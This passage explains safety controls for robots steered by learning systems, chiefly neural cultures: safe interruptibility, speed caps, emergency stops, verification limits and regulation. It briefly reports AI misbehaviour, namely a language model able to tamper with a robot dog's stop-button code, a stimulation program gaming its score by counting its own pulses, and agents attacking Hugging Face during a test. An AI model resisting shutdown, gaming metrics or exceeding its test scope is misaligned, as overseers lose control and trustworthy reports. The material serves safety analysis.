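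Part of the solution is to make the stop override the robot's action, so that it isn't just another event in the surroundings. The rest depends on how the algorithm learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two algorithms that keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how good each action *a* is in each state *s*. After every move they shift the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = *r* + γ × the highest *Q* available in the next state

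Sarsa target = *r* + γ × the *Q* of the action that actually came next

The reward for the move is *r*, and γ is the discount rate. Suppose driving on past the technician's bench is worth 10, stopping there is worth 0, and a detour is worth 7. The technician stops the robot half the time. With no reward on the way and γ close to 1, Q-learning values the route past the bench at about 10, because it counts only the best action there, which is driving on, even if the technician sometimes prevents it. Sarsa averages over what happened and gets about 5, so its robot takes the detour. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the technician forced.

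They were unsure whether every algorithm is easy to repair, and mentioned methods that search for a policy directly as a possible exception. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one with a button that disables the off switch. It groups policy-gradient methods with Sarsa. A2C and PPO, two of the programs that the Pong cultures were compared with, are policy-gradient methods. If one server trains several robots together, interrupting them may change what it learns for all of them, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

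Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised learner that can cope with any deterministic, computable world. This counts against the idea that a capable enough learner must resist being switched off, although no real computer could run the idealised one.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, but a robot that falls off a workbench may not be able to get back. They also require the stop to fail sometimes so that the learner keeps exploring. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of ignoring a stop signal at step *t* can be as high as 1/ln *t*, which is 14% after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. The designer can choose a lower rate, and a signal that continues for several steps would soon work, but this is too unreliable for an emergency stop. Separate hardware should stop the robot, with safe interruptibility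 used to control what it learns from being stopped.

### Allowed commands, speed and force

The interface software can refuse any command that isn't on a fixed list. If the sample-carrying robot's list is "forward", "left", "right" and "stop", nothing the learner does through that interface can open a valve or send an email. The software should treat unrecognised output as "stop". The list can't prevent harmful uses of allowed commands, since "forward" is still allowed when somebody is standing in front of the robot. The four commands can also be combined into over a million ten-command sequences, far too many to test in a real room.

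The EU's new Machinery Regulation similarly bars a control system with "self-evolving behaviour" from making a machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space" (EUR-Lex). The manufacturer must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026).

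Caps on speed and force limit the damage an allowed command can do. The current edition of the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218-1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and mechanical or software limits on movement. It also sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, as the manufacturer IDEC explains.

An engineer can work out a speed cap from the stopping distance. With a delay of a quarter of a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a robot that must stop within 25 centimetres can go no faster than about 0.62 metres a second. If it has to wait two seconds for a slow neural culture to respond, the cap falls to about 0.12 metres a second. If a conventional sensor stops the motors directly, the culture's delay no longer affects the cap.

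A robot needs a limit on force as well as speed. A 100-kilogram robot moving at 0.1 metres a second hits someone with the same average force, 50 newtons, as a 1-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre a second, if both stop within a centimetre. But if the robot pins a hand against a wall, the force depends on how hard the motors push, so even a slow robot can crush the hand. The companion standard, ISO 10218-2, distinguishes between a person who can move away and one who is trapped. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the standard limits pressure as well as force, since 50 newtons may only push someone when applied through a padded surface but will pierce skin when applied through a needle.

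A cap protects people only if it keeps working when a part breaks. ISO 10218-1 therefore relies on functional-safety standards, including ISO 13849-1, for the parts of a control system that keep people safe. For example, a designer might fit two speed sensors and have the robot stop whenever they disagree.

The standard is written for workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes service robots that the public can approach, and it doesn't cover the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile platform or of carrying acids. An engineer building the sample-carrying robot would therefore also need other safety guidance.

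The Machinery Regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety system. According to the European Parliament's summary, safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour need a third-party assessment. A design in which the learner steers and fixed circuits enforce the speed limit would avoid that category and be easier to test. But Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article, points out that the EU has removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules and that replacement safeguards may not arrive until August 2028.

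### A stop that the learner can't edit

An emergency stop needs its own route to the motors, one that neither the learner nor the interface software can change. Palisade's robot dog had no such route, so the language model could interfere with the code behind the stop button.

The relevant standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015* says that a single human action must trigger the stop, and its *Safety of machinery* adds that releasing the button must not restart the machine. Designers also have to choose how the machine stops. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes category 0, which cuts the power to the motors at once, and category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power. Cutting the power at once might make a robot on a ramp roll backwards or a gripper drop a flask. A controlled stop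 avoids this only if the braking system still works.

An emergency stop can end a dangerous movement, but it can't undo what happened before someone pressed the button, or recall an email or payment that has already been sent. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and react, a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels 1.5 metres before it starts to brake. The Machinery Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

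### Cutting down the network connection

A robot that carries samples across a laboratory doesn't need the internet. Smithsonian magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* argues that walling an AI system off from the internet "defeats the purpose" of building it, which may be true of a system meant to answer any question, but not of this robot. A culture that researchers operate remotely does need a connection, but its spikes could go only to a storage server that can't pass commands on to anything else.

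If a system must act over a network, the operator can block all traffic except to named machines and allow only certain kinds of message. This stops a learner from reaching unrelated systems and makes intrusion harder. The learner can still harm the machines on the list, and the method fails if the barrier has a flaw, as happened in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Machinery Regulation requires that neither losing nor regaining a connection creates a hazard. A robot could meet this rule by stopping whenever it has received no message for 200 milliseconds. At 1 metre a second, it would travel 20 centimetres before braking. It should also discard commands that arrive late. Otherwise, if "forward" was sent ten times during a break, the robot might carry out all ten commands when the connection returns, perhaps with someone now in front of it.

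### Human approval and staged release

Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo. Suppose a person checks each message from the earlier system, which sent one by mistake about every 17 minutes. If they wrongly approve one mistaken message in 20, one will go out about every five and a half hours. The system makes ten choices per second, too many for a person to check, so the designer still has to decide in advance which ones need approval.

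The person who approves messages can still make mistakes. In the off-switch game, the possibility of human error also gave the robot less reason to defer. Someone who has approved 200 correct messages may stop reading them. If a language model wrote the request, the person should see the sensor reading behind it as well as the model's explanation.

Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. The robot might start in a pen with foam walls, move to an empty laboratory, and work near people only after it has met targets the engineer set beforehand. Rare faults can still go undetected. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 10,000 hours of use. A trial of ten robots for 100 hours each has only about a 10% chance of finding it. With 1,000 robots in use, it would appear about every ten hours. The operator therefore has to keep monitoring the robots after release and be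 able to withdraw all of them quickly.

### Whether anyone can prove a program harmless

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that a simpler safeguard, checking a program before running it and blocking it if it could hurt anyone, cannot work for every program. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for all programs.

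The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could take any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T*, with input *I*, that can't hurt anyone by itself. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if *T* finishes, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
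4. Harm could therefore tell us whether *T* finishes, for every *T* and *I*. Turing showed that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open a gas valve if it found one. To know whether the valve would ever open, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

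The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a checker that is right about every program. A checker could still be right about a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues compare the problem to "busy beavers", tiny programs that run for as long as possible before stopping. When they wrote, nobody knew whether a five-state program that stops after 47,176,870 steps was the record holder. The bbchallenge collaboration proved in 2024 that it was, even though no general procedure exists for settling such cases.

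A checker could also be cautious and block everything it can't prove safe. This could still protect people, but it would block some safe programs and prevent some useful work. It also wouldn't meet the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues, who count a system as containable only if the control strategy stops the harmful actions and allows the rest.

They accept that engineers can formally verify restricted programs, and give train scheduling as an example. Their objection is that a superintelligence would be too general for such restrictions, because it would have to run any program and take in the state of the whole world. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to verify the learner itself. But an engineer can instead verify a small, fixed program between the learner and the motors:

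speed sent to motor = the smaller of (speed requested, speed cap)

The result never exceeds the cap, whatever the learner requests. If requests are 16-bit numbers, a computer can prove this by checking all 65,536 of them in an instant. The proof holds whether the learner is a simple reflex, a language model or a layer of neurons, but it doesn't cover a broken motor or a robot that slowly tips over a flask of acid.

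### Which limits work on living neurons

The methods that change how a system learns are much harder to apply to a culture than those that restrict its outputs.

| Limit | Use with a neural culture |
|---|---|
| Training in simulation | Possible, but each culture has to learn separately and may lose the skill before it reaches the real robot |
| Stopping learning | No reliable equivalent, because the tissue keeps changing |
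| Constrained or safely interruptible learning | Only for conventional software that helps to train the culture |
| Command list, caps, emergency stop and network limits | Yes, if fixed software or hardware enforces them |
| Human approval | Yes, and a slow culture gives people more time |
| Staged release | Yes, but each new culture has to go through the stages again |

A culture can keep changing after the teaching signal ends. A drug might help prevent this if it stopped the connections between neurons from changing while still letting signals through, but the drugs in the cart-pole study also blocked the signals.

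Frequent testing is the practical substitute for freezing the culture. A culture that takes two to four seconds a move makes 900 to 1,800 moves an hour. If an operator tests it every hour and its behaviour goes wrong at a random moment, it will make 450 to 900 bad moves on average before the next test. The caps and the command list have to keep the harm from those moves tolerable.

The tissue cannot be made safely interruptible because nobody can edit its learning rule the way Orseau and Armstrong edited Sarsa's. Interruptions can also bias what the training software learns. If a technician had stopped the 20-second attempt in the earlier cart-pole example after five seconds, the program would have lowered the training neuron's value from 12 to 9.9 instead of raising it, even though the pulses did not cause the attempt to end early. Discarding interrupted attempts would avoid this error,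 but Orseau and Armstrong warn that it can also bias learning. If technicians mostly stop dangerous attempts, discarding them removes evidence of the danger from the program's data.

It is also unclear how the Machinery Regulation would classify a culture. A culture that keeps changing seems to fit "self-evolving behaviour", so the rules on task and movement space would probably apply. But the regulation requires third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components that use "machine learning approaches", and a manufacturer could argue that living neurons don't count as machine learning.

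Staged release uses up much of a culture's life. If the neurons in a CL1 last six months and the stages take three, half their life is over before the robot enters full service. Engineers would do better to focus most of their testing on the fixed limits, which stay in place when a technician replaces the neurons.

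## How scientists, ethicists and regulators have assessed the risk

Researchers have written a good deal about whether neurons in a dish could suffer, and much less about whether a machine steered by those neurons could get out of control. The second question comes up mostly in journalism and in a few lines of the ethics literature. Artificial systems get far more scrutiny because developers and outside organisations test them for dangerous behaviour.

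### Rogue xenobots and cells that can't escape

A writer in Smithsonian magazine asks what would happen if xenobots "go rogue" and harm their surroundings, and whether a kill switch would control them. Xenobots are tiny living machines that a team led by Sam Kriegman built from the cells of an African clawed frog. A program tries out designs in simulation, and the team builds the best ones from 500 to 1,000 living cells. Xenobots can move, push small objects and repair themselves.

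The writer's reason is that living things are harder to predict than mechanical robots. This is a fair concern about xenobots released into the sea to collect microplastics, one of the uses the article mentions. It applies less to a neural culture, which can't leave its chip and acts only through software. The writer also worries about the internet, but only in connection with superintelligent AI.

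New Atlas' interview with Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, includes the opposite argument, that a self-learning system "contained to the biology" would be "arguably a hell of a lot safer" than software that could copy itself. This is true of the risk from copying, but a culture confined to its dish could still injure someone if it controlled a robot.

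When the company's machines were still prototypes, Kagan said in the interview that he expected neurons in a dish to eventually last 5 to 10 years. If they do, any unwanted behavior a culture learns could also last for years.

Kagan also said the company wanted to make the technology available even for uses it found "a bit out there", though it supported some ideas more than others. People had asked whether the cells could play music, test for epilepsy or mine Bitcoin. When the interviewer mentioned military funding that Monash University had announced for the work, Kagan confirmed that the company was collaborating with Monash but did not elaborate. To judge the danger, outsiders would want to know much more about who uses the cultures and for what.

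Kagan told New Atlas that "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough". This is a reasonable point about consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure in cells grown in a dish, but a poor reason to delay rules on physical safety. A regulator can limit a robot's speed without understanding the system that controls it.

### What the company's ethics paper covers

Kagan set out his position more fully in *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a 2023 paper written with Gyngell and four other academics. They divide the foreseeable problems into two groups: concerns about how people use the technology, and uncertainty about whether it could become conscious. They see "compelling reasons" to expect the technology to become central to autonomous machines that act in real time, because brains cope well with changing surroundings,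 learn from few examples and can recover from serious injury.

The uses the paper examines most closely are drug testing, disease modeling and computing that needs less energy. One problem it raises is that most stem-cell lines come from people of European ancestry, so a drug that works on those cells may not work for everyone. The paper doesn't discuss the accidents an autonomous machine can have, and it doesn't analyze unsafe exploration or how to stop a connected device.

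Kagan and colleagues recommend "anticipatory governance", which means looking for likely benefits and harms early and adjusting the research as evidence comes in. They prefer this to "obstructive precautionary measures" that give too little weight to the benefits. One benefit they mention is that a neural culture could replace a monkey in some drug tests. This would follow the subsidiarity principle, which says researchers should experiment on the subject with the lowest moral status that still lets them answer the question.

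A ban on the research could lead to more experiments on animals, which is a good argument against one. But limits on connected devices, such as a cap on a robot's speed, wouldn't prevent any drug tests, so this argument gives little reason to oppose them.

Kagan declares that he works for Cortical Labs, owns shares in it and holds related patents. The other authors declare no conflicts. Kagan told New Atlas that some of them had earlier written a paper that more or less called for prohibition. The company responded by pointing out what it saw as errors, and later invited them to work together. He presents their change of mind as a success for open discussion. That may be right, but some of the company's early critics are now its collaborators.

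Milford and colleagues are much more cautious. They want experiments like the Pong one "strictly curtailed" until researchers have some agreement on what consciousness is and how to measure it, though they think a moratorium on all related research may go too far. They propose limits on the number and type of neurons, what experimenters use them for, and how long experiments last.

These limits are meant to prevent suffering, but two of them would also help with control. A rule on uses could keep cultures away from dangerous machines, and a time limit would restrict how long a culture could learn. A limit on the number of neurons would help less, since even a small culture can steer a heavy robot.

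### The debate about consciousness

Milford and colleagues base their argument on the free energy principle, the theory the developers themselves use. Mark Solms and Karl Friston have extended it into a theory of consciousness in which growing uncertainty feels unpleasant and shrinking uncertainty feels pleasant. If this theory were right, and a more complex culture were conscious, the unpredictable pulses used in the Pong training could be unpleasant for it.

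They then turn to four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering:

1. The system has conscious experiences.
2. It has a model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
3. It has preferences that events can frustrate, which puts it in a bad state.
4. It can't distance itself from that state.

Milford and colleagues doubt that so few neurons could be conscious, and they don't claim that the Pong cultures met these conditions. Their argument is weakest on the second condition. They suggest that a culture might have a rudimentary model of itself because it adapts to its surroundings. The small program that learned the grid task also adapts to its surroundings, and hardly anyone would say that it has a self.

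Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, argue that worry about organoid consciousness is premature. Researchers have long studied pieces of brain that surgeons removed from people or animals. This tissue can be much larger than an organoid, has a mature structure and may have stored memories, yet people generally don't regard it as conscious. They argue that it would therefore be odd to worry more about an organoid. However, someone could also resolve this inconsistency by worrying more about the removed tissue.

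Many neuroscientists dismiss the idea of a conscious organoid because organoids have no body, no senses and no interaction with their surroundings. Harris and colleagues find this argument too simple. It also weakens when an engineer connects the tissue to a robot, which supplies a crude version of all three. Someone who relies on the argument should therefore be more cautious about an organoid that controls a robot than about one kept in an incubator.

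Measurements haven't settled whether biological computers are conscious. One candidate measure is the perturbational complexity index, which doctors find by sending a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and calculating how complex the response is. It helps distinguish people who are awake from those who are asleep or under anaesthetic. Milford and colleagues point out that infants and adults score differently on such tests, so nobody would know how to interpret a score from neurons in a dish. Kagan and colleagues add that a pulse could raise the index in systems that nobody would call conscious.

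Another proposed marker of consciousness was criticality, the balance between order and chaos that cultures approached while playing Pong. Kagan told New Atlas that his team's results clearly showed it was not such a marker, because it appears in any complex system in a structured environment. He is probably right that the cultures weren't conscious, but rejecting the marker because unconscious cultures show it requires separate evidence that they are unconscious.

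Kagan also said that experiments even on a conscious culture might be justifiable if the work led to a cure for dementia, just as people already accept experiments on animals. Evidence of consciousness might therefore not stop the research. According to Harris and colleagues, he told *Nature* in 2025 that he "wouldn't use the word sentient going forward", though he had used it before.

### When a program counts its own pulses

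Harris and colleagues come closest to analysing loss of control. They consider an AI program that stimulates an organoid, reads the response and decides what to do next. Each electrical pulse leaves a mark in the recording that looks like a large spike. A poorly trained program that had to raise the spike rate could keep sending pulses and count the marks as spikes.

Suppose an organoid fires 5 spikes a second, and the program sends 20 pulses a second without affecting it. If the recording counts the pulses as spikes, it will show 25 a second, an apparent fivefold improvement. If the stimulation silenced the tissue completely, the recording would still show 20.

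To prevent this, Harris and colleagues recommend judging the program on several measurements at once and filtering out the marks left by pulses. For programs that control stimulation or drug delivery, they also suggest fixed limits on the settings, safety interlocks and full activity logs. Engineers could use most of these sensible precautions on a robot too.

In this example the program games the score, which would probably harm the organoid and the experiment. Harris and colleagues don't discuss a machine steered by the tissue, but their ratings of other risks are useful for thinking about one. They rate a risk "observed" if the problem has already occurred in related AI or biomedical work, "plausible" if it is credible but hasn't yet occurred in systems combining AI with organoids, and "possible" if people have speculated about it without evidence either way. The last column below applies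 their ratings to the sample-carrying robot.

| Risk | Rating | What it could mean for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Large differences between batches of organoids | Observed | A replacement culture drives differently from the one that passed the tests |
| Data unlike the training data | Observed | The robot meets a glass door for the first time |
| Cyberattack | Observed | An intruder changes the culture's input or the robot's commands |
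| Reward hacking in a closed loop | Plausible | The robot circles to earn its teaching signal |
| Consciousness | Possible | Staff may hesitate to kill the culture |

Harris and colleagues object to worries about artificial general intelligence and human extinction spreading from AI ethics into organoid ethics. They think vivid scenarios and hype distract from existing problems such as biased data and poor privacy, and could lead to needless laws or an unjustified moratorium. They are right that no current cell culture supports the idea of machines taking over. But a robot that knocks someone down is also out of control, and we can work to prevent that without taking a view on extinction. Three of the risks in the table have already occurred in related fields, so they deserve attention by Harris and colleagues' own standard.

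They also warn that people may credit an organoid with learning that took place in the AI program. They suggest testing the same program with different organoids, and the same organoid with different programs. Investigators could run these tests after an accident. If the fault appeared with every organoid the program controlled, they should suspect the program first.

The four authors declare no commercial interests. The field is small, however, and one author, Frederic Gilbert, previously wrote with Kagan about the ethics of the Pong experiment.

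### An ethicist in the laboratory

The field's founders said from the start that they wanted ethicists involved. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) describes the February 2022 meeting at Johns Hopkins University that produced the Baltimore Declaration. The declaration calls on researchers to watch for any sign of consciousness in organoids and guard against it, and also mentions the rights of cell donors.

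The workshop's ethics group listed five questions, two about consciousness and pain and two about what researchers owe to donors. The fifth asked about the technical, ethical and legal boundaries of the field, which could cover the control of machines, but the group didn't say so. Morales Pantoja and colleagues also suggest asking researchers to fill in a questionnaire about possible bad consequences of their work. It could easily include a question about what the organoid's output can reach. Employees of Cortical Labs and of another company, AxoSim, helped write the report.

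A later review by Thomas Hartung and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins, *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, lists robotics among the field's applications. It describes a spider-shaped robot that Alysson Muotri's team controlled with an organoid's electrical activity. When the robot came close to a wall, a computer sent pulses back to the organoid. The only safety question in the review is whether organoid systems can be reliable and not prone to "dysfunction or uncontrolled growth", and the review says they need strict quality control.

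Hartung told Spichak in 2026 that experiments were still "so far away" from anything relevant to ethicists. Even so, his laboratory has an ethicist at every meeting so that people can discuss problems before they arise. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark also work with bioethicists.

Hartung's remark is easier to defend for consciousness than for physical safety, because neurons have already steered real robots. A bioethicist also may not be the best person to spot a physical danger. An industrial robot designer is more likely to ask what the wheels will do if all the neurons fire at once.

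### How people test artificial systems

Large AI companies test new language models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon, and publish some of the results. Outside organisations, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, also run tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of control as a separate risk. The report covers general-purpose AI, such as language models, but not neural cultures.

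No organisation appears to run comparable tests on biological computers. This is partly reasonable, because testing whether a layer of neurons can write malicious software would be pointless. It would make more sense to run simpler tests, such as connecting cultures to a simulated robot, giving them a teaching signal whenever the robot delivers samples or drives in circles, and recording how many cultures learn to circle.

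They would need to test a fair number of cultures. If none of 20 learned to circle, up to 14% of such cultures could still learn to, at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 cultures, with none learning to circle. Cortical Labs has 120 units in Melbourne, so a test of this size looks feasible.

Tests on artificial systems also show how testing can go wrong. METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. An outside tester of neural cultures should therefore be free to publish unfavorable results, and should begin with a simulation that isn't connected to anything else.

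### Whether the AI Act covers neurons

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition allows for systems that adapt after release, and it mentions neither silicon nor living cells.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system accept biological systems as machine-based if they provide computing capacity. A CL1 would probably count as machine-based under the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. A court might also ask whether a culture "infers" its outputs, as the definition requires. Inference would be harder to argue for a robot that uses its neurons only as a fixed reflex.

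Classifying a neural culture as an AI system wouldn't by itself subject it to much safety testing. Most of the Act's strict duties apply only to high-risk uses, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. That exemption would probably cover most neural cultures today.

Harris and colleagues report that the Act treats medical devices using AI as high-risk, but say it is unclear whether a system combining AI with an organoid counts as a medical device. In their view, any change to the organoid or the AI model would require validating the whole system again. Living tissue changes all the time, so if regulators applied this literally, no approval would last long. A workable rule would have to set how much change is acceptable and how often to check for it.

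### Rules for machines and rules for cells

The EU's Machinery Regulation is more directly relevant to robots, because it restricts control systems with self-evolving behaviour. It also requires that people can correct such a machine at any time to keep it safe. Nobody can reliably remove a single learned behaviour from a neural culture, but a manufacturer could argue that changing the interface software or lowering the speed cap meets this requirement. No court appears to have tested that interpretation.

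The regulation excludes machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. It would probably cover a robot that carried samples every day, but it might not cover the same robot built for a three-month experiment, even though that robot could hurt someone just as badly. Ordinary workplace safety law would still apply to the laboratory.

Guidelines on stem cells deal with different questions, so a project could satisfy them without anyone examining a robot connected to the cells. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research saw no evidence that neural organoids were conscious or could feel pain, and it didn't ask for specialised review of ordinary organoid experiments. The US National Academies' report of the same year, as Hartung and colleagues describe it, covers neural organoids, transplants of human neural tissue, and animals with human neurons.

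According to Hartung and colleagues, the United States restricts federal funding for research that mixes human and animal cells but has few other formal policies on organoids. The UK relies on its general rules for medical research and human tissue, while Germany's ethical traditions impose more constraints. Hartung and colleagues want countries to agree first on donor consent, the review of embryo and chimera research, complex organoids with cognitive abilities, and data sharing. Their plan leaves guidelines on advanced neural interfaces until later, within 5 to 10 years, which seems too slow because companies already sell such interfaces.

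Remote use makes the division between these rules more awkward. Suppose a company in Berlin rents a culture in Singapore to steer a delivery robot. Singapore's rules on human cells would cover the donor and the tissue, and the Machinery Regulation would cover the robot. The robot's manufacturer would have to assess its risks before selling it, but if the culture died a month later and a technician in Singapore connected a new one, the assessment would describe the old culture rather than the one now steering the robot.
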